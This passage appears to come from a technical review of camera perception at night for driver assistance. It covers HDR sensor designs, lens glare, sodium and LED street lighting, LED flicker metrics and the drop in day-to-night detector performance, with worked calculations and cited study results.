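Split pixels avoid the difference in timing because each contains a large light detector and a small one that collect light simultaneously. In the design simulated in *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), the small detector is 100 times less sensitive and can measure light much brighter than the level that saturates the large one. But it takes up area that the large detector could use to collect light in the dark. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) reports that the SuperCCD SR, an earlier sensor with pixels of two sizes, never dominated the market because it lost resolution and was complicated to make. The paper proposes an irregular arrangement of large and small pixels to avoid the false patterns that a regular grid produces in fine detail.

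An overflow capacitor lets a single light detector collect much more charge. When the detector fills up, further electrons spill into the capacitor, and the electronics read both. *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, by Innocent, Velichko and colleagues, describes a sensor from the chip maker onsemi whose pixels hold 600,000 electrons this way and cover 110 dB in one exposure. The whole signal comes from the same period, so there is no ghosting, though a long exposure still causes motion blur. The large capacitor also adds read noise, because each electron changes its voltage only slightly. *Real-time Tone Mapping* (2020), a survey, reports that the saturation level of overflow designs can also vary and that dark current adds more noise.

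Manufacturers combine these methods. *Automotive 2.1 µm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Samsung sensor with split pixels, in which the two detectors differ tenfold in sensitivity and the small one has an overflow capacitor. The ratio of its capacity, 210,000 electrons, to its noise, 0.83 electrons, gives 108 dB, and the difference in sensitivity adds 20. Yoo and colleagues report 120 dB rather than 128. They measure the range from the light level at which the SNR, including shot noise, reaches 1, and their figure is for a chip at 85 °C, where dark current is higher. Figures from different makers are comparable only if they use the same definition and temperature.

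The onsemi sensor has a dynamic range of 110 dB, which it can extend with a second, very short exposure. Measurements by Innocent and colleagues show the trade-off between total range and the quality of the join between the two exposures.

| Long exposure divided by short exposure | Total dynamic range | SNR where the two exposures join |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 143 dB | 32 dB (40 to 1) |
| 70 | 146 dB | just under 30 dB (about 30 to 1) |
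| 100 | 150 dB | 26 dB (20 to 1) |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 to 1, a shape that differs from its background by 5% is hard to make out in a single pixel. This matters little for the coat, because its signal of 14 electrons is far below the level where the two exposures are joined. It matters more for bright regions such as lit signs and the glow around lamps.

### What compression removes

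The onsemi sensor produces 26-bit values and compresses them to 16 bits on the chip. This loses fairly little detail, since 16 bits give 65,536 levels. Converting the picture to 8 bits for the network loses more. If a curve spreads 120 dB evenly over 256 levels, each level covers 0.47 dB, a brightness step of 5.6%. Surfaces that differ in brightness by 5% can then fall on the same level, even if the sensor recorded the difference clearly. Many ISPs adapt the curve to each region of the picture, which preserves more local contrast.

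One workaround is to keep the exposures separate. *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a stereo camera that takes a long exposure for objects and lanes and a short one for lights and signs. Its designers wanted to cover a thousandfold range of brightness at night and judged that compressing this range into one image would lose too much information. They calculate depth from each exposure and merge only the depth maps.

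Onzon and colleagues merge the exposures inside the detector. Each exposure passes through the network's early layers, and a trained module then weights them location by location. In a tunnel, it gives more weight to the short exposure for the area outside and to the longer ones for the interior. On a test set of driving scenes, this raised mAP by 2.7% over a conventional merged image and by 2.3% over a neural-network merging method. Choosing the exposure well may matter more. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) reports that exposure control trained together with the detector beat conventional automatic exposure by more than 6 points of mAP. The gains from merging and from exposure control come from different comparisons, and neither is specific to night driving.

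Extra dynamic range has helped only slightly on average in simulations. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) compared merged exposures with the best single exposure at 10 to 500 lux and found no substantial difference in how well a network detected cars. But brightness in those images typically spanned a ratio of only about 500 to 1, or 54 dB, which a conventional sensor can cover.

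Liu and colleagues used 2,000 harder scenes of simulated country roads with headlamps, street lamps and a variable sky. They compared the split-pixel sensor with its large photodetector used alone at low gain. The detection score for cars was 0.39 with both. For people, it rose from 0.224 to 0.244 with the split-pixel sensor, which they do not consider significant. They argue that average scores hide the benefit in the scenes that need it, such as a tunnel exit or a motorcyclist in front of headlamps. This is plausible, since few objects in a large dataset are right beside a lamp, but they support it with individual images rather than a separate score for such cases.

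In another of their simulations, a sensor with some clear pixels in place of green ones scored 0.35 for cars, compared with 0.32 for a standard colour sensor. Clear pixels collect more light, which extends the dynamic range at its dark end.

### Why a better sensor does not remove glare

Even a sensor with unlimited range records only the light that reaches it, and near a headlamp much of that light comes from the wrong place. Dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening scatter the lamp's light across the image. Where it forms a smooth haze, it is known as veiling glare. If a pedestrian has luminance $L_p$ and her background $L_b$, her contrast is $|L_p - L_b|/L_b$. Glare adds the same luminance $L_v$ to both, so the difference stays the same while the background gets brighter:

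$$C = \frac{|L_p - L_b|}{L_b + L_v}.$$

With $L_p = 0.05$, $L_b = 0.1$ and $L_v = 0.4$ cd/m², the contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.1. On the 8-bit curve described above, the difference between the pedestrian and her background would shrink from 13 levels to 2. An HDR sensor would measure the two luminances correctly, as 0.45 and 0.5 cd/m², but the contrast would still be 0.1.

Very little stray light is needed to do this. A glare of 0.4 cd/m² is 8 millionths of the luminance of the low beam in the earlier example, and reflections inside the lens can be far stronger. According to Liu and colleagues, a coated lens surface typically reflects less than 1% of the light, and stray light must reflect at least twice to reach the sensor, so a pair of surfaces typically contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's intensity. But a ten-thousandth of the low beam's 50,000 cd/m² is 5 cd/m², a hundred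 times the luminance of the coat. Most such reflections are out of focus, so they are larger and fainter than the lamp, but they can easily still be brighter than a dark coat.

Glare also adds noise, because its photons arrive at random like any others. In the previous section's example, the pedestrian's coat and the hedge give 14 and 20 electrons per pixel at 30 m. If glare adds 80 electrons to both, the difference is still 6 electrons, but its random error doubles from 7.2 to 14.6. The table applies the same glare at all three distances because the glare comes from the oncoming lamp, not the car's own headlights.

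| Distance | Contrast SNR of the whole figure, no glare | With glare of 80 electrons per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 52 | 26 |
| 60 m | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 m | 2.2 | 0.8 |

At 60 m, the glare lowers the pedestrian's signal-to-noise ratio below the Rose criterion of about 5. If the glare level were known exactly, software could restore the original contrast by subtracting 80 electrons from every pixel. It could not subtract the random variation in the glare, so the values in the last column would stay the same.

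Flare-removal software also can only estimate the glare. Developers usually train it on clean pictures with artificial flare added, such as the 7,000 flare images in Flare7K. Liu and colleagues object that the lamps in ordinary pictures are saturated, so nobody can tell how bright they were or how much flare they should produce. They also note that flare from a broad source such as a headlamp depends on the lamp's shape, which a pasted-on pattern does not reflect. Removal can still help a network that has trouble with haze and streaks, as denoising can, but a natural-looking result does not prove that a pedestrian's outline is correct.

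To see how exposure affects flare, Liu and colleagues used a Google Pixel 4a phone to photograph a cyclist in front of headlamps at night, and simulated a similar scene with a motorcyclist. Both riders became easier to see as the exposure rose from 5 ms, but at 40 ms flare covered much of them. A longer exposure brightens the flare and the rest of the scene by the same factor, but the flare spread because more of it had reached the pixels' limit.

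The simulated split-pixel sensor made the motorcyclist more visible because its small detectors were not saturated in that part of the image. It also kept a deer on the dark roadside visible. A wider dynamic range can therefore reveal a person whom flare would otherwise hide by saturating the pixels, but it does not restore the contrast lost to flare.

### Which effects cause misses and which cause false detections

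Saturation mainly causes missed detections, because anything in front of or right beside the lamp disappears. It also erases colour, because the red, green and blue pixels all reach their maximum, so a red traffic light can appear white in the image.

Bloom looks similar but arises in the sensor, when electrons from a full pixel spill into its neighbours. It enlarges the lamp, hides what is next to it and can leave coloured spots. Designers can largely prevent it by draining the excess charge away from neighbouring pixels. Innocent and colleagues found that the unevenness caused by bloom stayed well below their threshold for excellent image quality, 1% of the bright pixels' signal, even at 125 °C. The glow around headlamps in pictures from such a sensor therefore comes mostly from the optics.

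Lens flare can cause both missed and false detections. Its haze lowers contrast and causes misses, as in the calculation above. The haze may also explain why oncoming high beams alone could cause failures in the proving-ground test by Tong and colleagues. Flare also creates streaks and bright patches that look like lamps. Liu and colleagues warn that flare from other cars' headlights can switch automatic high beams on or off at the wrong time.

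Reflections on a wet road mainly cause false detections. They are real light from the scene, so neither a clean lens nor an HDR sensor removes them, and a lamp's reflection can be as sharp as the lamp itself. *ProvRain* (Varathakumaran and Paramanandham, 2025) found that on rainy nights a detector for vehicle lights mistook reflections and rain streaks for cars. A wet road also reflects much of a car's own headlight beam forwards, away from its camera, so the road surface looks darker and lane markings can be harder to detect.

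### Oncoming headlights as an early cue

Stray light from headlamps can reveal a car before it comes into view. On a country road at night, drivers notice a glow on a guardrail or in the trees and expect a car around the bend. *Combining Visual Saliency Methods and Sparse Keypoint Annotations* (2022) cites a rural study in which drivers detected oncoming vehicles 1.3 seconds before they were directly visible, and another study that found a lead of only 0.3 seconds in towns. In the rural study, drivers detected vehicles on average 1.7 seconds earlier than a production driver-assistance camera, which detected them only once their headlamps were directly visible.

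Saralajew, Ohnemus and colleagues published the recordings from that study as the PVDN dataset, described in *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021). It contains 59,746 greyscale images from 346 scenes on rural roads, taken by the test car's front camera at 18 frames a second. The researchers marked 157,835 lights from oncoming vehicles. About half were reflections or glows, and the rest were headlamps in direct view. The camera alternated between short and long exposures, which the dataset labels "day" and "night", although all the images were taken at night.

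Annotators marked each light with a single point at its brightest spot, because boxes proved unreliable. When seven experts drew boxes around the same lights, their boxes overlapped with the average box by a median of 59% for a reflection and 52% for a headlamp, which is barely above the 50% usually required to count a detection as correct. Saralajew and colleagues think the large area of glare around the headlamp led the experts to choose very different box sizes.

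*Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector for these lights. Simple rules pick out spots brighter than their surroundings, and a small neural network classifies each spot as coming from a vehicle or not. The detector uses the short exposures, in which lights stand out better against the background, whereas a dark pedestrian needs a long exposure. It found 80% of the marked lights, and 85% of its boxes contained one. YOLOv5x, a large general-purpose detector, found slightly fewer lights (76%), but 99% of its boxes contained one.

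To avoid false alarms, a tracker accepts a light only after it has appeared in at least five frames. On 39 sequences, the system with the tracker detected oncoming vehicles 1.6 seconds earlier on average than the production camera, and about as early as human drivers. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, they come 71 m closer in that time. The production camera missed the vehicle in 18 sequences, so its average covers only the other 21. The comparison also leaves out computing time.

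Ewecker and colleagues then used the system to control a car's glare-free high beam, which dims individual LEDs to avoid dazzling other drivers. In one drive, light from an oncoming car first appeared on a guardrail between trees. The system dimmed that part of the beam 2.6 seconds later, before the car itself was visible, while the production camera took 3.8 seconds. On a powerful test computer, the system processed 90% of images fast enough to keep up with the camera.

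Ewecker and colleagues estimated distances by assuming a flat road, and their estimates were typically 12% too long for headlamps and 32% too short for reflections. Dimming a headlight requires less accuracy than braking, and they think the positions may be too imprecise for automatic emergency braking or for planning the car's path. They tested only rural roads, where the brightest light usually leads to the right car. In a town, street lamps and multiple vehicles would make it much harder to match each glow to its source.

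Rain makes that matching harder too. Varathakumaran and Paramanandham trained a network to remove rain from PVDN images, starting with clean pictures and adding artificial streaks in stages. With this network, the share of relevant lights their system found rose from 78.3% to 88.5%, and its rate of successful early warnings rose from 66% to 89%. But the system slowed from 20 to 14 frames a second, below the camera's 18, so it would have to skip some frames. They used only the long exposures, apparently mistaking the short ones for daytime images, so they did not test whether a shorter exposure would have reduced the false detections.

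## Sodium and LED lighting

Two street lamps with the same lux reading can affect a camera very differently. A sodium lamp emits light at only a few wavelengths, so the camera records little or no colour. An LED lamp has a fuller spectrum, but many LEDs switch on and off hundreds of times a second. The flicker is too fast for people to see, but a camera with a short exposure may record the lamp as dark.

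### What reaches the colour pixels

A low-pressure sodium lamp emits nearly all its visible light at about 589 nanometres (nm), which is yellow-orange. A high-pressure sodium lamp spreads its light over a wider band around that wavelength and adds weaker lines elsewhere, so its light is a paler orange with little blue. A white LED has a blue-emitting chip, usually peaking near 450 nm, under a phosphor that converts part of the blue light into a broad band from green to red.

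A single drive can pass under all these lamps. *Citizen Science to Assess Light Pollution with Mobile Phones* (2022) covers a city where 76% of the street lamps were high-pressure sodium and 17.4% were LED. *Night sky photometry and spectroscopy performed at the Vienna University Observatory* (2013) found that Vienna had fluorescent lamps in residential areas and high-pressure sodium lamps on main streets, crossroads and suburban highways.

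The signal in a pixel depends on the lamp's spectrum $L$, the share of light that the surface reflects, $\rho$, and the pixel's sensitivity, $S_c$, where $c$ is red, green or blue:

$$R_c = \int L(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

Under low-pressure sodium light, only one wavelength contributes, and the integral shrinks to

$$R_c = L\,\rho(589)\,S_c(589).$$

The red pixels respond strongly at 589 nm, the green ones moderately and the blue ones hardly at all. A surface affects these signals only through its reflectance at 589 nm, which scales all three equally, so their proportions are the same for every surface. A red jacket and a grey wall that both reflect 20% of the light at that wavelength produce identical readings. The camera still records differences in brightness, so the image is effectively black and white with an orange tint.

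### What white balance can restore

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue signals by separate gains so that a white surface comes out white. Under low-pressure sodium light, this turns the orange picture grey. A red jacket and a wall that had the same three values before white balance still match afterward. A neural network could use other pictures of jackets to guess that this one is red, but nothing in the frame would support the guess.

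High-pressure sodium light contains some blue, but amplifying the blue signal also amplifies its noise. Suppose a white patch gives 100 electrons in a red pixel and 10 in a blue one, with a read noise of 3 electrons. The random error is about 10 electrons in the red pixel and 4.4 in the blue. To make the patch look white, the camera multiplies the blue signal by 10, which raises its error to about 44, or 44% of the signal.

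This makes white and yellow lane paint harder to tell apart, because they differ mainly in how much blue they reflect. If the yellow paint reflects an eighth as much blue as the white, a blue pixel collects 1.25 electrons from the yellow and 10 from the white, and the difference is only 1.6 times its random error. An LED delivering four times as much blue light would raise that ratio to 4.4. Averaging over many pixels helps under either lamp, as it did for the pedestrian's coat, but it blurs the boundaries between colours.

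White balance also usually applies one set of gains to the whole image, although a night scene often has several kinds of light. If the gains suit a sodium street lamp, road lit by white headlamps turns blue. An amber traffic signal may turn nearly white, because an amber LED emits at about 590 nm and the camera cannot distinguish its light from the street lamp's.

In a white paper, IEEE's P2020 working group on automotive imaging (IEEE, 2018) asked that car cameras keep red, green and amber distinguishable under such varied lighting, but did not expect them to reproduce colours exactly. The group listed no existing standard for testing either this ability or automatic white balance.

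### Whether the type of lamp affects detection

Traffic-light recognition depends on colour more than most driving tasks. TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a guide from a developer of driving software, notes that cameras are the only major automotive sensors that can recognise traffic lights. The position of the lit lamp also helps, but at night the housing around it may be invisible. Colour also distinguishes tail lamps from headlamps, and therefore a car ahead from one approaching. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) describes how software can infer a car's position in the dark from its lamps, and warns that software may confuse them with street lamps and signs.

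Signals and tail lamps produce their own light, so a sodium street lamp does not remove their colour, although the camera's white balance may shift it. Reflective signs return much of the light from the car's headlamps, which are usually white. Colour loss is worst for things lit only by the street lamp, such as clothing, distant lane paint and the bodywork of other cars. Dark clothing has little colour to begin with, and a detector can still use the person's shape and brightness.

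There is little evidence that lamp colour affects detection. The National Academies' *Gaps and Emerging Technologies in the Application of Solid-State Roadway Lighting* (2024) reports a test of automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, on a closed road in Virginia. A 2019 Subaru Outback with two forward cameras approached a stationary adult mannequin at 20 or 30 mph. The researchers lit the road with LEDs of three colour temperatures, from an orange 2,200 K to a neutral white 4,000 K, and set the road's luminance to 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 cd/m².

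The table compares the odds that the car braked for the mannequin under street lighting with the odds on the same road without it. Odds are the chance of braking divided by the chance of not braking. If the car braked in half of the unlit trials, an odds ratio of 2.34 would mean it braked in 70% of trials with the lamps on, and 0.73 would mean 42%. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

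| LED colour temperature | 0.3 cd/m² | 0.6 cd/m² | 1.0 cd/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 K | 1.20 | 2.34* | 0.73* |
| 3,000 K | 0.62* | 1.93* | 1.60 |
| 4,000 K | 1.21* | 1.42* | 1.04 |

The researchers concluded that colour temperature had no major effect. The table supports this in that no colour was consistently best. The 2,200 K lamps, for example, had the highest odds at the middle level and the lowest at the top level. Surprisingly, more light did not reliably help either. One possible reason is low contrast. In earlier experiments that National Academies cites, cameras could not detect an object whose luminance matched its background. At 20 lux, the higher of the two light levels on the mannequin, a matte surface that reflects 15% of the light has a luminance of 0.95 cd/m², almost the same as the road at its brightest setting.

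Speed and road surface affected braking more than the colour of the lamps did. The odds of braking were 90% lower at 30 mph than at 20 mph, and 72% lower on asphalt than on concrete, which reflects more light. The test used only one car and included no sodium lamps. A 2,200 K LED is a poor substitute because its light, though orange, covers a broad range of wavelengths.

Tests with human drivers support the same conclusion. *Comparing LED Lighting Systems* found no significant overall advantage for either 3,500 K or 6,000 K LEDs. The two lamps gave similar brightness contrast, but colour contrast depended heavily on the lamp, the object and the observer.

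Evidence about replacing sodium lamps with LEDs is weaker still. In the IPVM forum discussion *Is LED lighting improving surveillance*, a contributor reports tests in which low-pressure sodium lamps turned surveillance video orange, while LEDs did not but caused some overexposure. These results agree with the physics, but they do not show whether a car would detect more pedestrians after the change. A city that replaces its lamps usually changes their brightness and direction as well, so even a clear improvement in detection would be hard to attribute to colour.

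### How a lit lamp disappears from a frame

Mains-powered sodium lamps also flicker, but predictably, at 100 or 120 times a second, which is twice the mains frequency. A camera can cancel this flicker by exposing for a whole number of cycles, for example 10 ms in Europe. LEDs in vehicles and signs, however, have no common frequency. Deegan points out in *LED flicker* that lighting engineers and camera engineers worked largely separately. The mismatch between LEDs and cameras became apparent only as both technologies spread.

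Most LED dimming uses pulse-width modulation, which switches the lamp fully on and off and varies the share of time it is on. In *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) explain that this method allows a wider range of brightness than reducing the current and avoids colour shifts. The main restriction is that the frequency must exceed 90 Hz so that people see a steady light.

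Suppose the lamp repeats its cycle every $P$ milliseconds and is on for $W$ of them, and the camera exposes for $E$. The exposure catches some light if it starts at any moment between $E$ before the pulse begins and the end of the pulse. Those moments add up to $E + W$ in each cycle. If the exposure starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance of catching any light is therefore

$$p = \frac{E + W}{P},$$

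as long as $E + W$ is less than $P$. Beyond that, the camera always catches some light. With a 10 ms cycle, a 1 ms pulse and a 1 ms exposure, the chance is 20%, and the lamp looks dark in 80% of frames. The frames that do catch it collect half a pulse on average, so its brightness varies as well.

### Beats and bands

The 80% figure is a long-run average, and the lamp can appear dark for many frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, a lamp that pulses at exactly 100 Hz completes three and a third cycles between frames, so the camera repeatedly samples the same three points in the lamp's cycle. The chance that one of these points catches the pulse is 60%, in which case the lamp is visible in every third frame. In the other 40% of cases, it appears dark in every frame.

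The timing of real lamps and cameras drifts. At 100.1 Hz, the lamp would look dark to the camera for 1.3 seconds, appear in every third frame for 2 seconds, and then go dark again. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 18 m during each dark period. Software that retains a traffic light's colour for a few frames can cover the short gaps between appearances, but it would have to retain the colour for about 40 frames to cover a dark period.

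Such slow patterns are called beats. When the lamp's frequency is close to a multiple of the frame rate, the beat frequency is the difference between the lamp's frequency and that multiple. Wittpahl and colleagues give the example of a 180 Hz lamp, which looks steady at 30 frames a second, while one at 180.5 Hz pulses once every two seconds. At 181 Hz it would pulse once a second, like a turn signal. A lamp that doesn't appear to pulse can also look constantly dark, if every short exposure falls between its pulses.

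A pulsed lamp makes everything it illuminates flicker. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of pixels slightly later than the row above, so some rows are exposed during a pulse and others between pulses, which produces bright and dark bands. *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal* (Sumner, 2020) shows that these bands and the changes between frames are the same effect, sampled from row to row or from frame to frame. In one of Sumner's examples, each row starts 40 microseconds after the last. With the 10 ms lamp and a 1 ms exposure, the picture would have bright bands 50 rows high separated by dark bands of 200 rows. In the 2,000-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 30 m away is about 117 rows tall and could fit entirely inside a dark band.

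At night the main exposure is usually too long for flicker to appear. A 30 ms exposure collects three full pulses in every row from the lamp that pulses every 10 ms. Flicker is mostly a daytime problem for cameras with a single exposure, but cameras that merge exposures are vulnerable at night too. They need the short exposure to record bright, pulsing signals, which saturate the long exposure and lose their colour. *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well*, a paper on an automotive sensor, describes this vulnerability as the main weakness of taking a long and a short exposure in turn.

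Pulsing can also make a tail lamp look like a brake lamp to a camera. Many cars use the same LEDs for both and pulse them to produce the dimmer tail light. With the 10 ms lamp and an exposure of 0.13 ms, a tail lamp would look dark in 89% of frames. In nearly 9%, the exposure would fall entirely within a pulse and record the LEDs at full brightness, the same as a brake lamp. The long exposure could distinguish the two lamps only if neither saturated it.

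IEEE's white paper shows a red traffic light that appears lit in one camera frame and dark in the next. According to the paper, flicker can also make a camera's automatic exposure unstable. Drivers using mirror-replacement cameras can mistake flickering headlamps for turn signals or an emergency vehicle. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) reports that deliberately pulsed light caused glare and dark bands in images from a commercially available driver-assistance camera.

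### Measuring flicker

IEEE set up the P2020 group in 2016 because carmakers and their suppliers had no common way to specify image quality. According to Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, the resulting standard came out in March 2025. IEEE SA, the association's standards body, lists flicker, flare, dynamic range, noise and colour among the properties the standard covers.

*A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes three measures from the P2020 group's work. The flicker modulation index is the difference between the brightest and dimmest readings divided by their sum. The flicker detection index is the share of readings in which the lamp stands out from its background. Modulation mitigation probability is the share of readings close to the expected brightness.

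The next table applies these definitions to the lamp with a 10 ms cycle and a 1 ms pulse. It assumes a dark background and counts any light at all as a detection. The expected brightness is that of a steady lamp with the same average output.

| Exposure | Detection index | Modulation index | Readings within 10% of expected brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20% | 100% | under 1% |
| 5 ms | 60% | 100% | 2% |
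| 10 ms | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 16.6 ms | 100% | 33% | 7% |

The last row shows that a camera can detect the lamp in every frame and still record flicker. An exposure of 16.6 ms captures one pulse in some frames and two in others, so the lamp's recorded brightness can double between frames.

Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 12 lamp settings with exposures of 5 and 11 ms. The longer exposure gave less modulation and more frequent detection. The third measure did not behave as intended because they based the expected brightness on a lamp that was always on. A lamp that is on for a tenth of its cycle could reach only about 40% of that level, even with the background light included.

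The choice of test frequency can also distort the results. Sumner calculates that a short test at 150 Hz, an exact multiple of the frame rate of a camera running at 30 frames per second, could miss 318 of the 360 degrees of the lamp's cycle. At 151 Hz, the largest gap would be 2.2 degrees. A camera could therefore pass at 150 Hz only because its exposures happened to coincide with the lamp's pulses.

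### What mitigation costs

The simplest remedy for LED flicker is to expose for at least one full cycle of the slowest lamp, or about 11 ms at 90 Hz. The longer exposure increases motion blur. In a car turning at 20° a second, the image moves by about 0.7 pixels during a 1 ms daytime exposure and by nearly 8 pixels in 11 ms. At night the camera needs the long exposure anyway, so the remedy adds little blur.

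By day, an exposure long enough to cover an LED lamp's full cycle would saturate an ordinary pixel. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes an onsemi sensor that stores the excess charge in an overflow capacitor. In simulations with a 16.6 ms exposure, the sensor detected every lamp whose cycle was shorter than the exposure. For very bright lamps, it also uses a second exposure of 0.13 ms, which often misses the pulse. It still detects those lamps, but the typical variation in their recorded brightness is larger than the average brightness.

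Heat makes the overflow design noisier, because the parts that hold the extra charge leak unevenly from pixel to pixel. Above 80 °C, this leakage was the main source of noise where the sensor switches from its ordinary signal to the overflow signal. Oh and colleagues reduced the leakage about 28-fold by changing the manufacturing process, which kept the SNR at the switch above 25 dB (about 18 to 1) at 100 °C.

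Another solution is the split pixel, which has a small light detector and a large one. The small detector is so insensitive that it can stay exposed for a full lamp cycle without saturating, while the large one takes a shorter, sharper exposure. The merged picture combines a blurred record of the lamp with a sharp record of everything else, and software has to reconcile them wherever something moves. Oh and colleagues note that merging also amplifies the small detector's uneven dark signal, which can become visible when the sensor is hot. The Samsung split-pixel sensor of Yoo and colleagues keeps its SNR above 25 dB when hot.

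Newer designs are meant to avoid splitting the detector. In *Performance Characterization and Tuning*, Feng, Kagawa and colleagues (2025) tested a pixel that divides the charge from a single exposure among several storage sites. This extends the range without a separate short exposure, which could miss the pulse.

Software can also repair flicker after recording, and *BurstDeflicker* (2025) provides a benchmark dataset for doing so in moving scenes. Such software can copy a traffic light's colour from a neighbouring frame if the light has not changed in between, but not if the lamp is dark in every frame. Training it for cars is difficult because a real camera cannot record the same moving scene with and without flicker. *ISET-LFM* (Jamdar, 2026) therefore simulates driving scenes with a flicker-free version of each sequence. Researchers can use these simulations to measure how well a method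 restores the lamps, but the results still need checking on real roads, where the flicker frequencies are unknown and several lamps pulse at once.

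## What detectors and segmenters get wrong at night

Noise, blur, glare and flicker all change the pixel values the network receives. Most of the results below come from published networks and public images, so they describe camera perception in general rather than any particular driver-assistance or driverless system.

### Missed objects, partial boxes and false cars

A detector trained in daylight misses many objects at night, especially small ones. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on about 32,000 daytime dashcam images. For objects above 96 by 96 pixels, its average precision (AP), averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%, fell from 0.653 by day to 0.356 at night, a loss of 45%. For objects of 32 by 32 pixels or less, AP fell from 0.199 to 0.080, a loss of 60%. Small objects cover fewer pixels,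 so noise averages out less.

Sometimes the detector finds the object but draws the box in the wrong place. Suppose headlamps light the lower 80 cm of a pedestrian 1.75 m tall and the detector boxes only that part. The IoU with the true box is 0.46, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the scoring counts both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, even though a car that braked for the box would still have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

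*NOD* (Morawski, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of night street photographs, labels each object with a box around its most probable full outline, including any part too dark to see. The results suggest that detectors often misplace boxes in the dark. Raising the required IoU from 50% to 75% reduced the AP of one version of their detector by 19% for moderately dark objects and by 45% for very dark ones.

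Lamps cause false detections. Varathakumaran and Paramanandham's rainy-night detector, described earlier, labeled reflections as cars. A network that learned to detect cars by their lamps, because the bodywork is too dark to see, has little other information to distinguish a car from a pair of headlights reflected in a wet road.

### Missing data or missing information

A detector can fail in the dark because it was trained on too few night images, or because the image doesn't contain enough information to find the object. NOD, an early close study of the difference between these two causes, contains over 7,000 handheld photographs with 46,000 labelled people, bicycles and cars. In a test set of 1,827 objects, Morawski and colleagues marked 810 as "extreme low light", meaning that darkness alone hid most of the object's edges.

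They first tested a detector trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, fewer than 0.23% of which show low light. They then trained it further on night photographs and tested it again. They also calculated what its overall score would be without the errors caused by extreme low light.

| AP50 | COCO only | After training on night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-light objects | 0.728 | 0.885 |
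| Extreme low-light objects | 0.217 | 0.643 |
| All objects | 0.457 | 0.749 |
| All objects, extreme low-light errors removed | 0.752 | 0.871 |

Much of the original failure came from a lack of night training data. Night training tripled the score for the darkest objects on the same test photographs, so the photographs already contained the information needed to find many of these objects. Part of the gain probably came from adapting to NOD's cameras, streets and labelling style, since the score for ordinary objects also rose, but the gain for the darkest objects was 2.7 times as large.

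The 0.24 gap that remained after training is harder to interpret. Missing information is the obvious explanation, but the darkest objects may also be smaller or farther away, and more training images might have narrowed the gap further. The annotators worked on photographs that software had brightened, so a person could see every labelled object in the brightened version. A pedestrian who stayed invisible even after brightening has no label, so a detector isn't penalized for missing her. The remaining gap may therefore overstate the loss of information for labelled objects, and it excludes objects for which all information was lost.

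Morawski and colleagues also plotted the network's internal description of each object. The extreme and ordinary objects formed separate groups, though without a sharp boundary, and training on night data did not merge them. One object with clearly visible legs fell among the extreme ones. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that a few well-lit parts aren't enough for the network to recognize a person.

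### Day and night scores on dashcam images

BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashcam images, is closer to what a car's camera records. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on its day images, night images or both. The day and night training sets were the same size, and each test set had 3,929 images. The table gives mAP50, from the smallest network to the largest.

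| Network | Trained on day: day / night | Trained on night: day / night | Trained on both: day / night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 0.465 / 0.349 | 0.326 / 0.432 | 0.464 / 0.458 |
| YOLOv9-S | 0.512 / 0.400 | 0.388 / 0.463 | 0.514 / 0.503 |
| YOLOv9c | 0.570 / 0.497 | 0.472 / 0.521 | 0.568 / 0.544 |
| YOLOv9-E | 0.595 / 0.512 | 0.503 / 0.534 | 0.592 / 0.560 |
| YOLOv7x | 0.605 / 0.504 | 0.513 / 0.548 | 0.608 / 0.571 |

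Detectors trained only on day images scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower at night than by day. Training on both day and night images shrank the gap to between 0.006 and 0.037. The detectors trained on both saw twice as many images, which may explain some of the improvement at night. It can't explain all of it, because training on night images alone also raised the night scores, using no more images than day-only training.

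The detectors trained on night images did worse by day than at night, even though daytime images are brighter and less noisy. A mismatch between test and training images can therefore outweigh better image quality. Still, every network did better at night after training on both day and night images than after training on night images alone.

After joint training, the gap between day and night performance remained wider for the three larger networks than for the two small ones, possibly because the larger networks can use fine detail in daytime images that night images lack. The small networks miss that detail even in daytime.

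Daytime scores are a poor guide to which detector is best at night. *A Study on Data Selection* also trained three other networks on daytime images only. YOLOv5s had the best day score of the four, an AP50 of 0.724, but came third at night with 0.436. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the lowest day score, 0.563, but came second at night with 0.443. Further daytime training can make night detection worse. In *DarkDriving* (2026), it cut YOLOv11's AP50 for cars at night from 0.316 to 0.166.

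*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) compares pedestrian detection by day and at night on EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street images. Without adaptation to night, one detector's average miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night, and another's rose from 15% to 19%.

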